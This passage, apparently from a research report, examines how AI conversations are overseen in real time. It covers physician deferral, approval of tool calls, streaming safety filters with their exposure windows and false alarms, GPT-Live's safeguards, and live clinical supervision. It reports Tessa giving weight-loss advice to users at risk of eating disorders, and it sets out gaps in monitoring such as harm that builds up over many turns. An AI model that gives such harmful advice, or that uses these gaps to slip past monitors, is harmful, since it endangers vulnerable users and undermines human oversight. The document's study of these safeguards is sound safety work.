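In an emergency the delay is dangerous. The patient with the swollen calf needs to hear "go to an emergency department today", which is individualized advice on a strict reading of the definition. If the physician opens the case the next morning, the patient has spent the night at home, just as they would have after the voice assistant's bad answer. A real service would need an exception for urgent cases, and patients would then receive advice that no person had reviewed. Written review did not fully solve the problem either.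 Raters found several cases across all three groups in which the final plan should have sent the patient to more urgent care but did not. The reviewers complained that the screen offered only two choices, and asked for ways to phone the patient, order tests or call an ambulance.

Reviewers also depend on the interview for information. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the "red flag" symptoms listed for each case, more than either group of clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues note that a good clinician would not need to ask about them all. Still, if nobody asked about breathlessness, a physician reading the transcript cannot tell whether the patient was breathless, and has to arrange another consultation to find out.

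Some existing services use looser forms of deferral. According to Vedadi and colleagues' review of related work, the US company K Health has a chatbot conduct the first interview and suggest diagnoses and treatments, then clinicians review the transcript and deal with the patient themselves. In India, ASHABot answers questions from community health workers and passes those it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. ASHABot defers according to its own uncertainty, whatever the subject, which keeps most answers immediate but gives no protection when the system is confident and wrong.

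### Approving actions instead of words

Deferral can work in live speech when a person is asked to approve an action. Many voice assistants can use tools, which are functions that do something outside the conversation, such as look up an order or issue a refund. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for developers, explains how to make a tool wait for approval. When the model tries to use the tool, the software sends a request to the developer's app, which can show a person the details and ask them to approve or reject the action. The tool does not run until the person approves. If they refuse, the app can send the model a message explaining why.

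Approval is feasible here because a tool call is short. A refund request might contain only an order number and an amount, which a person can read in seconds. The conversation can continue while they read if the assistant has something harmless to say. OpenAI notes that the assistant cannot handle new requests while a tool is running, and suggests having it announce what it is about to do or use a filler phrase.

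In the guide's example, the user sees the request. Whether that amounts to oversight depends on the risk. Users can tell whether the assistant has picked the wrong order, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the company's rules allow a refund, and they have an interest in saying yes. In another of OpenAI's examples, the app sends a refund request and the conversation history to the company's server, where a separate AI agent evaluates the request. A company could have an employee do this instead, but the customer would have to wait.

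Developers can also let one approval cover every later use of the same tool in a session. This spares people repeated interruptions, but the tool may then take actions they never specifically approved. Someone who approves a £10 refund this way might also be authorising a £500 refund ten minutes later.

If a reviewer approves only actions, what the assistant says goes unchecked, so it might promise a refund that the reviewer then rejects. Many of the conversations that matter most also involve no tool call to approve, as when a voice assistant harms the patient with the swollen calf by telling them to rest.

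### Approving the answers in advance

A chatbot can also work like a telephone menu, using only sentences people have checked beforehand. Tessa, a US chatbot for preventing eating disorders, shows what this protects and how the protection can be lost.

Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to deliver a programme of eight text conversations to women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder, and wrote its replies themselves. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how they reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users over six months to see how those replies worked in practice.

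Many of Tessa's scripted replies worked badly in conversation. When Tessa asked one user to name some things that made them feel good about themselves, the user answered that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user said they had felt best about their body when they were underweight and could see their bones, and Tessa praised them for recognising a moment of confidence. An expert reading the script would have seen nothing wrong with either reply. The experts who approved the script could not check each sentence against everything a user might say.

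The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. After a user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, for instance, they changed Tessa's response from congratulating the user to thanking them for thinking about the question. The new reply no longer praised the plan to stop eating, but it did not challenge the plan either, because a reply that has to suit every possible comment cannot say much about any particular one.

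Tessa invited users to commit to "NO FAT TALK" but could not answer when one asked what that meant. A user who wrote about "hurting myself" with negative conversations triggered the system's suicide check, got stuck in a loop of repeated questions, and gave up.

Fixed replies made reviewing quick. Reading the transcripts took at most 60 hours over the six months, or about four seconds per user comment, and each corrected reply helped every later user who triggered it. The team found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user comments it reviewed after 10 March 2020. In a randomised trial, Tessa reduced concerns about weight and shape among young women, so its limited conversation was still useful.

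#### What changed when Tessa could write its own replies

Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added an "enhanced question and answer feature" based on generative AI. The feature let Tessa compose answers that nobody had written or approved.

In the spring of 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, was promoting Tessa, a chatbot whose development it had funded, while preparing to close its telephone helpline. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and recommended eating no more than 2,000 calories a day, with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. A focus on losing weight can feed an eating disorder, though such advice might sound ordinary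 to most people. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that this was less than a week after the charity's plans to replace helpline staff with the chatbot became news. NEDA later said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa had been separate decisions.

NEDA and Cass disagree about who approved the change. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have agreed. Either way, the experts' earlier approval no longer protected users, because the experts had checked a list of sentences and the upgrade allowed Tessa to go beyond it. As in the case of the Florida lawyer who filed the wrong document, the released text was not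 what the reviewers had approved.

In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder organisation had already complained that Tessa was telling users to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws said those lines were prewritten, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, said her team had not written them. If both are right, somebody added text to the script without the designers' review, and a prewritten answer has not necessarily been read by the right people. Rauws also described an earlier incident in 2023 in which the generative feature gave an answer outside NEDA's guidelines.

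*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that Tessa was ever purely scripted, because even the early version used an AI algorithm to help it deliver suitable replies. Chan and colleagues also call it a hybrid, but in the programme they designed, the algorithm classified comments as positive or negative and helped select a reply that a person had written. It could lead to the wrong approved reply, as when a user turned down a challenge with "No, sorry" and Tessa responded as if they had accepted, but it could not write new advice such as a diet plan.

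#### The price of a fixed script

Other chatbots still use fixed scripts. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates JEM, which offers information about eating disorders and short exercises for managing unhelpful thoughts. Users choose from buttons or type a question. If JEM cannot match the question to a prewritten answer, it says it is "just a simple bot", directs the user back to the buttons and gives contact details for crisis services.

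Among the 230 people who completed a survey, average satisfaction was 76.1 out of 100 in Australia and 78.8 in Canada, and more than nine in ten said they had found the information they wanted. Nobody reported harm during the study, although Sharp and colleagues did not assess every safety outcome. The survey was voluntary, and people who gave up on JEM after it failed to understand them were probably less likely to complete it. The results suggest that a script can satisfy people whose questions its writers foresaw, but they are much weaker evidence about other users.

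The Eedi trial gives a rough measure of what prewritten text can lose. After a hint written in advance for their specific mistake, 65.4% of pupils corrected their answer, compared with 93.0% after a supervised chat with LearnLM. Some of that gap probably reflects the extra time and attention a chat provides, and a larger set of prewritten replies might have done better than a single hint. But four-option maths questions are close to the ideal case for a script, because the writers of the hints know every wrong answer a pupil can select. A script for worried patients would have to leave gaps, because nobody can list in advance everything they might say.

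Sharp and colleagues suggest that future versions of JEM could combine scripted safety rules with some generated text to make conversation more flexible. Such a system would have to recognise which questions need an approved answer, and keep doing so as the conversation developed. Maxwell first asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, and it gave her the calorie targets only after she asked for more details.

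## Can software check speech while it is being produced?

A person needs several seconds to check a sentence, which is too long for speech. Software can judge a piece of text in a few milliseconds, and companies that offer AI models generally run an automatic filter on what their models write. But developers built most of these filters to read finished text, and in a live conversation the user has received most of a reply before it is finished.

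### Delay or leak

If a model writes 20 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), a 160-token reply takes eight seconds to write, and a filter that needs the whole reply cannot start until then. If the service holds the text back, the user looks at an empty screen for eight seconds. If it shows each word as it arrives, an unsafe opening sentence stays on screen for most of that time, and the user may read it before it is deleted. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the period in which a user may already have seen unsafe output the exposure window. A faster filter barely shortens this window, because writing the reply takes up nearly all of it.

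Software can check a reply as it is produced by repeatedly running a filter on the text so far. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Judgment to Interference*, using classifiers trained on complete replies. One of them, based on the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5, let through 93.3% of harmless replies when it checked them whole but only 63.2% when it checked them as they were produced, so it wrongly stopped more than a third. A smaller classifier, ModernBERT, dropped less, from 96.9% to 90.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the drops to the difference between partial replies and the complete ones used in training.

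A streaming filter, which judges a reply while the model is still producing it and can stop it, therefore needs training on unfinished text.

### Judging each new token

Li and colleagues built such a filter, the Streaming Content Monitor. It scores each token for harm as the model produces it, using the user's prompt and the reply so far. They needed training examples that showed where in a reply the harm lay, but existing collections mostly labelled whole replies or short human posts.

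Their dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 prompts with replies, 12,837 of them harmful and 16,245 harmless. They began with some 43,600 replies, partly from an existing dataset and partly from an "uncensored" model that they used to produce more harmful ones. A language model then labelled every sentence, and the researchers dropped any reply whose sentence labels contradicted its overall label. Within each harmful sentence, they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, but not function words such as prepositions.

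This method is crude, and in "Hide the poison in the dog's dinner" it marks "dinner" as harmful along with "poison". Li and colleagues chose it after checking two subtler methods by hand and finding their results unreasonable. One compared the word probabilities of models with and without safety training, and the other asked a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. They accept that parts of speech cannot capture every way a reply does harm.

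During training, the monitor has two scorers that share one representation of the text. The first scores each token, and the second scores the whole reply once it is complete. Training tries to minimise a combined error:

total error = α × token error + (1 − α) × whole-reply error + β × inconsistency penalty

The constants α and β set how much each part counts. The penalty enforces the rule that a harmful reply must contain at least one harmful token. If *r* is the score for the whole reply and *t* is the highest score of any token in it, the penalty is −log(1 − *r* + *r* × *t*). For a reply that scores 0.9 as a whole, the penalty is 1.27 if the highest token score is 0.2, but only 0.05 if it is 0.95. In this way, what the second scorer learns from complete replies helps the first to judge incomplete ones. Li and colleagues remove the second scorer after training because it is no longer needed.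 When they trained the largest version without the penalty, the share of harmful replies it caught fell from 97.2% to 92.4%.

The operator also decides how many harmful tokens, *k*, the monitor must find before it stops a reply. In the tests, raising *k* increased the share of stopped replies that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful replies caught from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low *k* for children's services and a higher one for customer service, where needless interruptions annoy people.

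With *k* tuned, the three sizes of the monitor reached macro F1 scores between 95.6% and 97.9%, close to those of the best classifiers on complete replies. F1 combines the share of harmful replies that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and macro F1 averages this with the same measure for harmless replies. The monitor needed only 18% of a harmful reply on average, and it stopped about half of harmful replies within the first 10%.

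Harmful replies in FineHarm average about 415 words, so 18 per cent is roughly 75 words, or 30 seconds when read aloud at 150 words a minute. Some of those words may be harmless, since the figure measures where the monitor stopped, not how much harmful text came before. In one example, the reply first explains that poaching is illegal and damages communities, then shifts with "However" to a step-by-step guide, and the monitor detects that shift. The test replies came from the same collection as the training data and were labelled in the same way, so accuracy could well be lower on other material.

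### Predicting what comes next

The Streaming Content Monitor was trained on labels for words already in the reply. Another common approach, boundary detection, trains a filter to find the first point at which a reply becomes unsafe. Both kinds of filter may have little evidence until some of the harm is in the text. Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard instead estimates how harmful the rest of the reply is likely to be. If a reply starts "To build a bomb, first you must", a boundary detector may still rate it safe because it contains no instructions yet, while StreamGuard should give it a high score.

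To produce training targets, the researchers cut replies off at many points. At each point, four language models wrote four continuations each, and an existing safety filter scored all 16 completed replies from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The target for that point is the average:

target = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) ÷ 16

If 12 continuations score 1 and the other four score 0, the target is 0.75. For a finished reply, the target is its actual label. An opening word such as "The" should usually get a low target, even if the original reply went on to be harmful, because so many different replies can begin with it. This writing and scoring happens during training. In use, StreamGuard produces its estimate directly from the text so far.

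The method also means developers don't have to mark the exact token at which each reply turns unsafe. Marking tokens is expensive, and the marks depend on how a particular model divides text into tokens. Kavumba and colleagues reused the same targets to train filters on other models, and a small filter based on Google's Gemma missed only 3.5% of unsafe replies.

They compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a leading boundary detector, on 813 unsafe replies, and measured false alarms on a separate set of harmless replies whose wording resembled unsafe ones. They also tried using the highest or lowest continuation score in the training target instead of the average.

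| Filter (8 billion parameters) | Stopped on time | Stopped late | Missed | Harmless replies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 replies and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of forecasting, because the two filters also use different underlying models and training data. A filter counted as "on time" if it acted by the end of the sentence labelled unsafe, so a user might have received the whole sentence. A filter from the Qwen3Guard family that read complete replies still scored slightly higher than StreamGuard across six standard tests, with an average F1 of 83.6% against 81.9%.

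The bottom two rows show that training on the worst of 16 imagined continuations catches more unsafe replies but also stops more that would have turned out fine. A reviewer who refuses a letter can point to the offending sentence, but because StreamGuard forecasts, it may stop a reply over a sentence the model never wrote.

### False alarms and half-finished sentences

A partial sentence can look dangerous even when the full sentence is safe. "You can leave it until Monday" is bad advice for the patient with the swollen calf, unless the assistant was about to add "only if a doctor has ruled out a clot". *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a filter that blocks a reply at the word "overdose" when the reply is about preventing one. Someone who has just taken too many tablets may urgently need the rest of that reply.

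Wang and colleagues measured how often filters wrongly block replies, using four sets of questions that sound sensitive but have harmless answers. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly blocked 28.37% of the replies, and a larger version blocked 11.41%. Their own filter, FreoStream, wrongly blocked 7.20%. When its fast token-by-token check raises an alarm, a second check predicts how the reply will continue and reasons about the whole reply. FreoStream stops the reply only if both checks agree. These questions are meant to provoke false alarms, so the rates in ordinary conversation should be much lower.

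Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a conversation. The largest Streaming Content Monitor wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless replies. If that rate held in use and the mistakes were independent, a harmless conversation of 20 replies would have a 37% chance of at least one needless interruption. And if only one reply in 1,000 were harmful, then in every million replies the monitor would catch about 970 harmful ones and stop nearly 23,000 harmless ones, so around 96% of its interruptions would be mistakes. Ordinary replies are probably easier to judge than those in FineHarm, where more than a third of the harmless replies answered harmful prompts. Still, a filter's accuracy on a test set that is almost half harmful is a poor guide to how often its interruptions will be justified.

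Waiting for the end of each sentence reduces the problem. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that holds each sentence in a hidden buffer and checks it while the model writes the next one. The user sees a sentence only after it passes, which restores some of the protection of prior review, with software in place of the reviewer. Each check takes 36 milliseconds on average. In a simulation with pieces of about ten tokens, checking added only that much time to the whole reply at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because nearly every check finished before the next piece was ready. The user also waits for the model to write the first piece, which takes half a second at 20 tokens a second.

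SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences, averaged over five tests. It wrongly stopped 7.41% of safe replies, with rates on individual tests ranging from about 4.5% to 15.2%. The 90.5% figure counts sentences from the start of the reply, so we can't tell from it whether SentGuard blocked the first unsafe sentence or let it through and blocked the next. Yu and colleagues tested only text. They warn that unsafe content in audio may unfold without clear sentence boundaries, and that a filter for speech would need another way to divide the audio.

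### Checking a voice through its transcript

Developers often check speech by checking its transcript. OpenAI's guide to building voice agents describes guardrails, which are checks that developers write for the text of the assistant's reply. A guardrail can be as simple as a search for a banned word. The software runs it as the text arrives, by default after every 100 characters and once more when the transcript is complete. If the guardrail finds a violation, the software cuts off the reply.

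Checking speech while it is being produced can work because the system produces it faster than the user can listen to it. According to OpenAI's *Realtime*, a technical reference for developers, the user's device may hold audio it has received but not yet played, and the software can discard that audio after an interruption. OpenAI's guide claims that a guardrail often cuts off unsafe output before the user hears it. How often this happens depends on the interval between checks. An interval of 100 characters is about 17 words, or seven seconds of speech at 150 words a minute. Developers can lengthen the interval to 500 characters, about 33 seconds, or run the guardrail only at the end, which brings back the problem of checking a reply after it is finished.

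A cut-off reply also leaves a poorer record. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* explains that the system cannot match transcript and audio precisely, so it cannot trim the text to the last word the user heard. Interrupted replies keep no final transcript. Unless the developer saves the text or the audio separately, a reviewer may be unable to tell how much of a dangerous sentence the user heard.

Checking the user's speech is harder. OpenAI's voice models in this system work directly from the audio, while a separate speech-recognition model transcribes what the user said. That transcript can arrive after the assistant has begun to answer, and OpenAI tells developers to treat it as a rough guide. Suppose the patient says "I can't breathe properly" and the transcript reads "I can breathe properly". A filter that reads the transcript will find no emergency, even if the voice model understood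 the patient. The voice model can also mishear the patient when the transcript is correct.

OpenAI also describes how developers can ask the voice model that answers the user for a second transcript after each of the user's turns. The model produces this transcript in a separate run with different instructions, so it could still be inconsistent with the model's answer.

Developers can turn off automatic replies and check the user's words before the assistant answers, though this makes the pause before each answer longer. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails*, the documentation for a tool that passes traffic between apps and AI models, describes this arrangement. The tool waits for the transcript of each turn and runs a filter on it, then either lets the model answer or has it speak a warning. However, if a developer selects a filter that does not support voice, the tool logs an error and starts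 without any filter.

#### GPT-Live's safeguards

GPT-Live, OpenAI's full-duplex voice model, has no fixed turns at which to pause and check. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes automatic checks on both the user's speech and the model's output as the conversation unfolds. When these checks detect potentially unsafe speech, the system can steer the model towards a safer answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support as text on the screen. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. For conversations about self-harm, the support includes details of crisis helplines that experts have vetted.

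False alarms do less harm when the system has several ways to respond. If it wrongly steers the model away from a harmless answer, the user may hardly notice, so OpenAI could let it steer on weak evidence. But wrongly ending a call with someone in distress could do serious harm.

It is unclear how well these safeguards work in live use. The system card's tests score the safety of the model's replies, and OpenAI's red teamers, who tried to provoke unsafe behaviour, did so with the system-level safeguards turned off. That is a sensible way to test the model's own training, but it does not show how quickly the safeguards act or how much they miss.

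Safety software that depends on GPT-Live's reconstructed messages must either check provisional text or wait for the final version while the assistant keeps talking. OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to outside developers in September 2026. The model supplies transcripts and response text itself and can detect turns, so developers can still attach their checks to the text and the turns.

### How long does the user hear unsafe speech?

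Three quantities determine the exposure window in speech. *D* is the amount of speech, in seconds, that the system has produced between the start of the unsafe words and the moment the check begins. *C* is the time the check takes. *B* is the amount of audio that is waiting to be played when the check begins. Then:

exposure window = max(0, *D* + *C* − *B*)

Suppose *D* is 3 seconds, *C* is 0.5 and *B* is 2. When the check begins, the system has produced three seconds of speech since the unsafe words started, but the user has heard only one because the other two are still waiting to be played. Playback continues for another half-second while the check runs, so the user hears 1.5 seconds in total, or about four words at an ordinary speaking pace. A negative result means that the check finished before the unsafe words reached the user, so the "max" sets the window to zero.

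Changing one quantity at a time gives these results:

| Situation | *D* | *C* | *B* | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 s | 0.5 s | 2 s | 1.5 s |
| The check runs ten times faster | 3 s | 0.05 s | 2 s | 1.05 s |
| The check begins sooner | 1 s | 0.5 s | 2 s | 0 s |
| Almost no audio is waiting | 3 s | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 3.3 s |
| Only the next check, seven seconds later, catches the words | 10 s | 0.5 s | 2 s | 8.5 s |

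The times are illustrative, though three seconds is a realistic value for *D*. If the software checks every seven seconds of speech, and unsafe words begin at a random point, the next check comes three and a half seconds later on average. A faster filter helps little because the filters that Kavumba and colleagues timed already take between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Most of the gain has to come from checking more often or keeping more audio in reserve.

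Checking more often means judging shorter fragments, which tends to cause more false alarms. Keeping more audio in reserve is difficult at the start of a reply, when the system has not had time to get ahead of the listener. The service could wait before playing anything. An extra delay of 1.5 seconds would close the window in the starting case, but that is about seven times the average gap between speakers that Stivers and colleagues measured in human conversation.

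Full-duplex speech makes a large reserve even harder to maintain, because the model has to keep adjusting to what the user is doing. Uberti and Malkani write that OpenAI minimised buffering throughout GPT-Live to make it respond quickly. This also leaves less time to stop an unsafe sentence before the user hears it.

The formula applies only to unsafe words that a filter eventually catches. If it misses them, the user hears everything.

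### What do these filters miss?

A transcript leaves out how people sound. Uberti and Malkani note that OpenAI's original voice system, which worked from a transcript, ignored tone and pacing. Newer models work from the audio and can respond to both, but a filter that reads only the transcript still misses them. If the patient with the swollen calf is gasping between words, the transcript may not show it. The assistant's tone matters too, since "you'll be fine" can sound comforting or dismissive. A filter that works from the audio could detect some of this, but it would need examples in which the voice, rather than the wording, makes the difference.

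The text filters would probably also let through the advice that endangered this patient. They check for categories such as violence, sexual content and help with crime, and "Rest the leg and book a routine appointment" fits none of them. It is good advice for a strained muscle. Only the swelling and the long flight make it dangerous, and recognising that takes medical knowledge. The guardrail agent in Google's g-AMIE avoided this difficulty by checking for any individualized advice, good or bad, which is why its patients had to wait for a physician.

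Harm that builds up over many replies is harder to catch. The Streaming Content Monitor, StreamGuard and SentGuard were all trained to judge one reply to one prompt. Every evening, for example, a voice assistant might answer a person's complaints about a friend with sympathy and an offer to keep talking, until the person stops calling the friend. A filter that stops replies scoring above 0.5 for risk would let through a hundred replies that each score 0.1. Adding up the scores does not solve this, because a long, harmless conversation would also eventually reach any fixed limit.

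Developers could give a filter the earlier turns along with the latest one. They would need long, labeled conversations to train it on, and some agreement about when sympathy becomes harmful. The GPT-Live system card suggests how difficult this is. OpenAI tested the model on recordings from users who had agreed to share them, choosing cases that its predecessor had handled badly. It found that failures in these recordings could be subtler than those on artificial prompts, and that the real conversations often had longer histories and more ambiguous context. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and the older model 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI says it is tracking emotional reliance through longer-term monitoring after launch. Such monitoring can reveal a pattern only after people have had the conversations that form it.

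## Can a person watch live and step in?

A streaming filter would probably let through advice to rest a swollen calf, but a clinician supervising the conversation live would object at once and could step in.

### Listening, coaching and taking over

Call centres have long supervised human staff this way. Their phone systems commonly let a supervisor listen silently, coach the employee without the caller hearing, or join the call and, if necessary, take it over.

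Suppose a nurse on a hospital phone line is talking to the patient with the swollen calf. A supervisor who only listens can't protect this patient, though the nurse may do better on the next call. A supervisor who can also coach the nurse, and who notices that the nurse hasn't asked about travel, can prompt the question before the patient hears bad advice. If the nurse has already recommended rest, the supervisor can prompt the nurse to correct the advice, or join the call and correct it directly. Taking over makes sense when the supervisor no longer trusts the nurse with the rest of the call.

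All of this could work with an AI system in the nurse's place. Coaching would mean sending the model an instruction partway through the conversation, much as GPT-Live's automatic safeguards steer it towards a safer answer. The instruction helps only if it arrives before the model's next reply and the model follows it. If a supervisor hears the audio at the same time as the patient and takes three seconds to recognise a bad sentence and press a button, the patient hears seven or eight more words.

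Call centres use these tools largely for training and customer service. Shorter calls or happier customers would be weak evidence that a supervisor can catch a rare piece of dangerous advice, so medical studies are a better guide.

### A physician for every conversation

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults completed a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and medical history. Unlike g-AMIE, it then told them possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician.

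A physician watched every conversation from beginning to end. The patient shared their screen on a video call, and the physician followed the chat with camera and microphone off. Seven physicians took turns in this role, with one assigned to each conversation. They had instructions to interrupt if any of four things happened:

1. There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
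2. The patient showed significant emotional distress related to the AI.
3. The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
4. The patient asked to stop.

As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call to answer concerns and correct any errors. The team first tried the arrangement on ten patients, then paused recruitment, read all the transcripts to check that the supervision was working, and made no changes.

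No supervisor stopped a conversation. On three occasions, the supervisor made a remark to the patient during or at the end of the chat. One was a question about symptoms that ruled out a possible emergency. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that the patient's past operation was still to come. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026 (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. The reason for the different counts is unclear, but both accounts report no safety stops.

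The first of the three remarks shows what a person can add. The supervisor noticed a gap in the conversation and filled it while the patient was still there to answer, which neither a streaming filter nor a physician reading the transcript the next day could have done.

#### Who was left out?

The clinic's staff had already judged that none of these patients needed emergency care. Someone with a swollen calf after a long flight might well have gone straight to a hospital and never reached AMIE. The study also excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, had more than one main complaint, or did not have English listed as their primary language.

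The study excluded patients with pregnancy-related or mental health concerns, based on the reason recorded for their appointment. This screening missed two of the 114 people who started, whose concerns emerged only during the chat because they wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason. The researchers then removed them from the study. A real service would also see such patients, and the same screening would not catch them all.

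The supervision also kept people out. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen, and many needed help setting up the call. About 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of device problems. Participants were younger than the clinic's urgent care patients overall, more than half of whom were over 60.

Patients knew that a physician was watching. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this probably discouraged them from testing AMIE, for example with misleading claims they had found online. A patient alone at home might be less restrained.

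### What can 100 uneventful conversations prove?

Zero stops in 100 conversations does not mean that the risk is zero. Suppose each conversation has the same chance, *p*, of needing a stop, and that the conversations are independent. The chance of seeing no stops in *n* conversations is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run of no stops would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

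*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 conversations, this comes to 2.95%. A shortcut is to divide three by the number of conversations, which gives 3%. AMIE's result is therefore compatible with a risk of nearly one stop in every 33 conversations, or about 300 stops if a health system held 10,000 of them.

The bound also concerns stops, not dangerous moments. A supervisor who overlooks a problem adds another uneventful conversation to the count. The physicians who edited AI-drafted messages in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. If AMIE's supervisors had missed dangerous moments at the same rate, the bound on those moments would be three times as high:

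| Conversations without a stop | Upper bound if supervisors notice every problem | Upper bound if they notice one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% |

Watching a chat is different from editing a letter, and nobody measured how often AMIE's supervisors missed something. The right-hand column only illustrates how much the answer depends on that miss rate.

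Even 100 may be too high a count, because the model changed partway through. After 50 conversations, AMIE had become slow, so the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the two models carry different risks, the upper bound for each is about 6%, because each had only about 50 uneventful conversations.

Eight weeks after the appointments, physicians reviewed the charts of the 98 patients who had attended and established a final diagnosis for each. In ten cases, AMIE's list had not included that diagnosis or anything very close to it. The supervisors could hardly have corrected all of these errors during the chat, since some diagnoses emerged only after tests or a visit to a specialist. The appointment protected these patients because a clinician could examine them there.

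#### Supervision of the video version

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) describes a version of AMIE that can see and talk to patients. The researchers tested it on 100 invented cases played by 15 actors, and physicians rated the recordings and transcripts afterwards. The main text describes no live safety supervisor. The clinic study's record of zero stops is therefore no evidence either way about the safety of the video version with real patients, and Nagda and colleagues say that version is not ready for them.

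On average, physicians rated the video version of AMIE at least as highly as they rated primary care physicians who consulted by video. The raters also found lapses that a live supervisor might have caught. In one case, an actor demonstrated movements of the left knee instead of the right, and AMIE did not notice. In others, it failed to tell the patient which warning signs to watch for. In separate automated tests, it scored only 24% on recognising tremors and 29% on judging a person's emotional state. A supervisor could help with both, but would have to watch the patient as well as follow what is said.

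### Following up while the chat continues

Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, was supervised more loosely. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for eight weeks, and the others went on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. The trial had no group that used Therabot without supervision, so it can't show how much the supervision contributed.

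Staff reviewed Therabot's replies only after it had sent them, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. They contacted participants 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, and intervened another 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts. There were 106 participants, and some may have needed more than one of these 28 interventions.

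In *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, Hepburn reports that when Therabot detected a possible crisis, a button flashed on the participant's screen, offering a direct connection to emergency services or a crisis line, and a member of the care team called or texted. Therabot kept responding even if the person ignored the button and refused to answer the phone. Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist who led its development, argued that cutting off someone in distress could do serious harm. He preferred to keep them in contact with something they were already willing to use.

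This argument is reasonable, but it means that the person and the chatbot carry on alone until somebody gets through. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Michael Heinz, the trial's lead author, says staff had to be ready to step in "possibly right away". Heinz and colleagues' summary of the trial reports the number of interventions but not how long they took. Participants often used Therabot in the middle of the night, when a quick response is hardest to staff. As of August 2026, Therabot was available only in approved research studies (Valley News, 2026).

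#### How quickly can staff reach someone?

A more recent study, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), did measure response times. It followed users of Sona, a mental health chatbot whose developer employs all three authors. A team of clinicians received an alert if a user reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire or, in the second phase, if software detected signs of them in a conversation. The software analyzed each conversation only after it had ended, so the clinicians could follow up but not interrupt.

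In both phases, clinicians first tried to contact people about 11 minutes after the alert on average, and always within an hour. Yet they reached only 31% of the people who triggered alerts in the first phase and 42% in the second, when they also used text messages. One person reported suicidal thoughts on the first questionnaire and did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later, the person triggered another alert, answered a text message, and described having made concrete plans. The clinician arranged an in-person welfare check.

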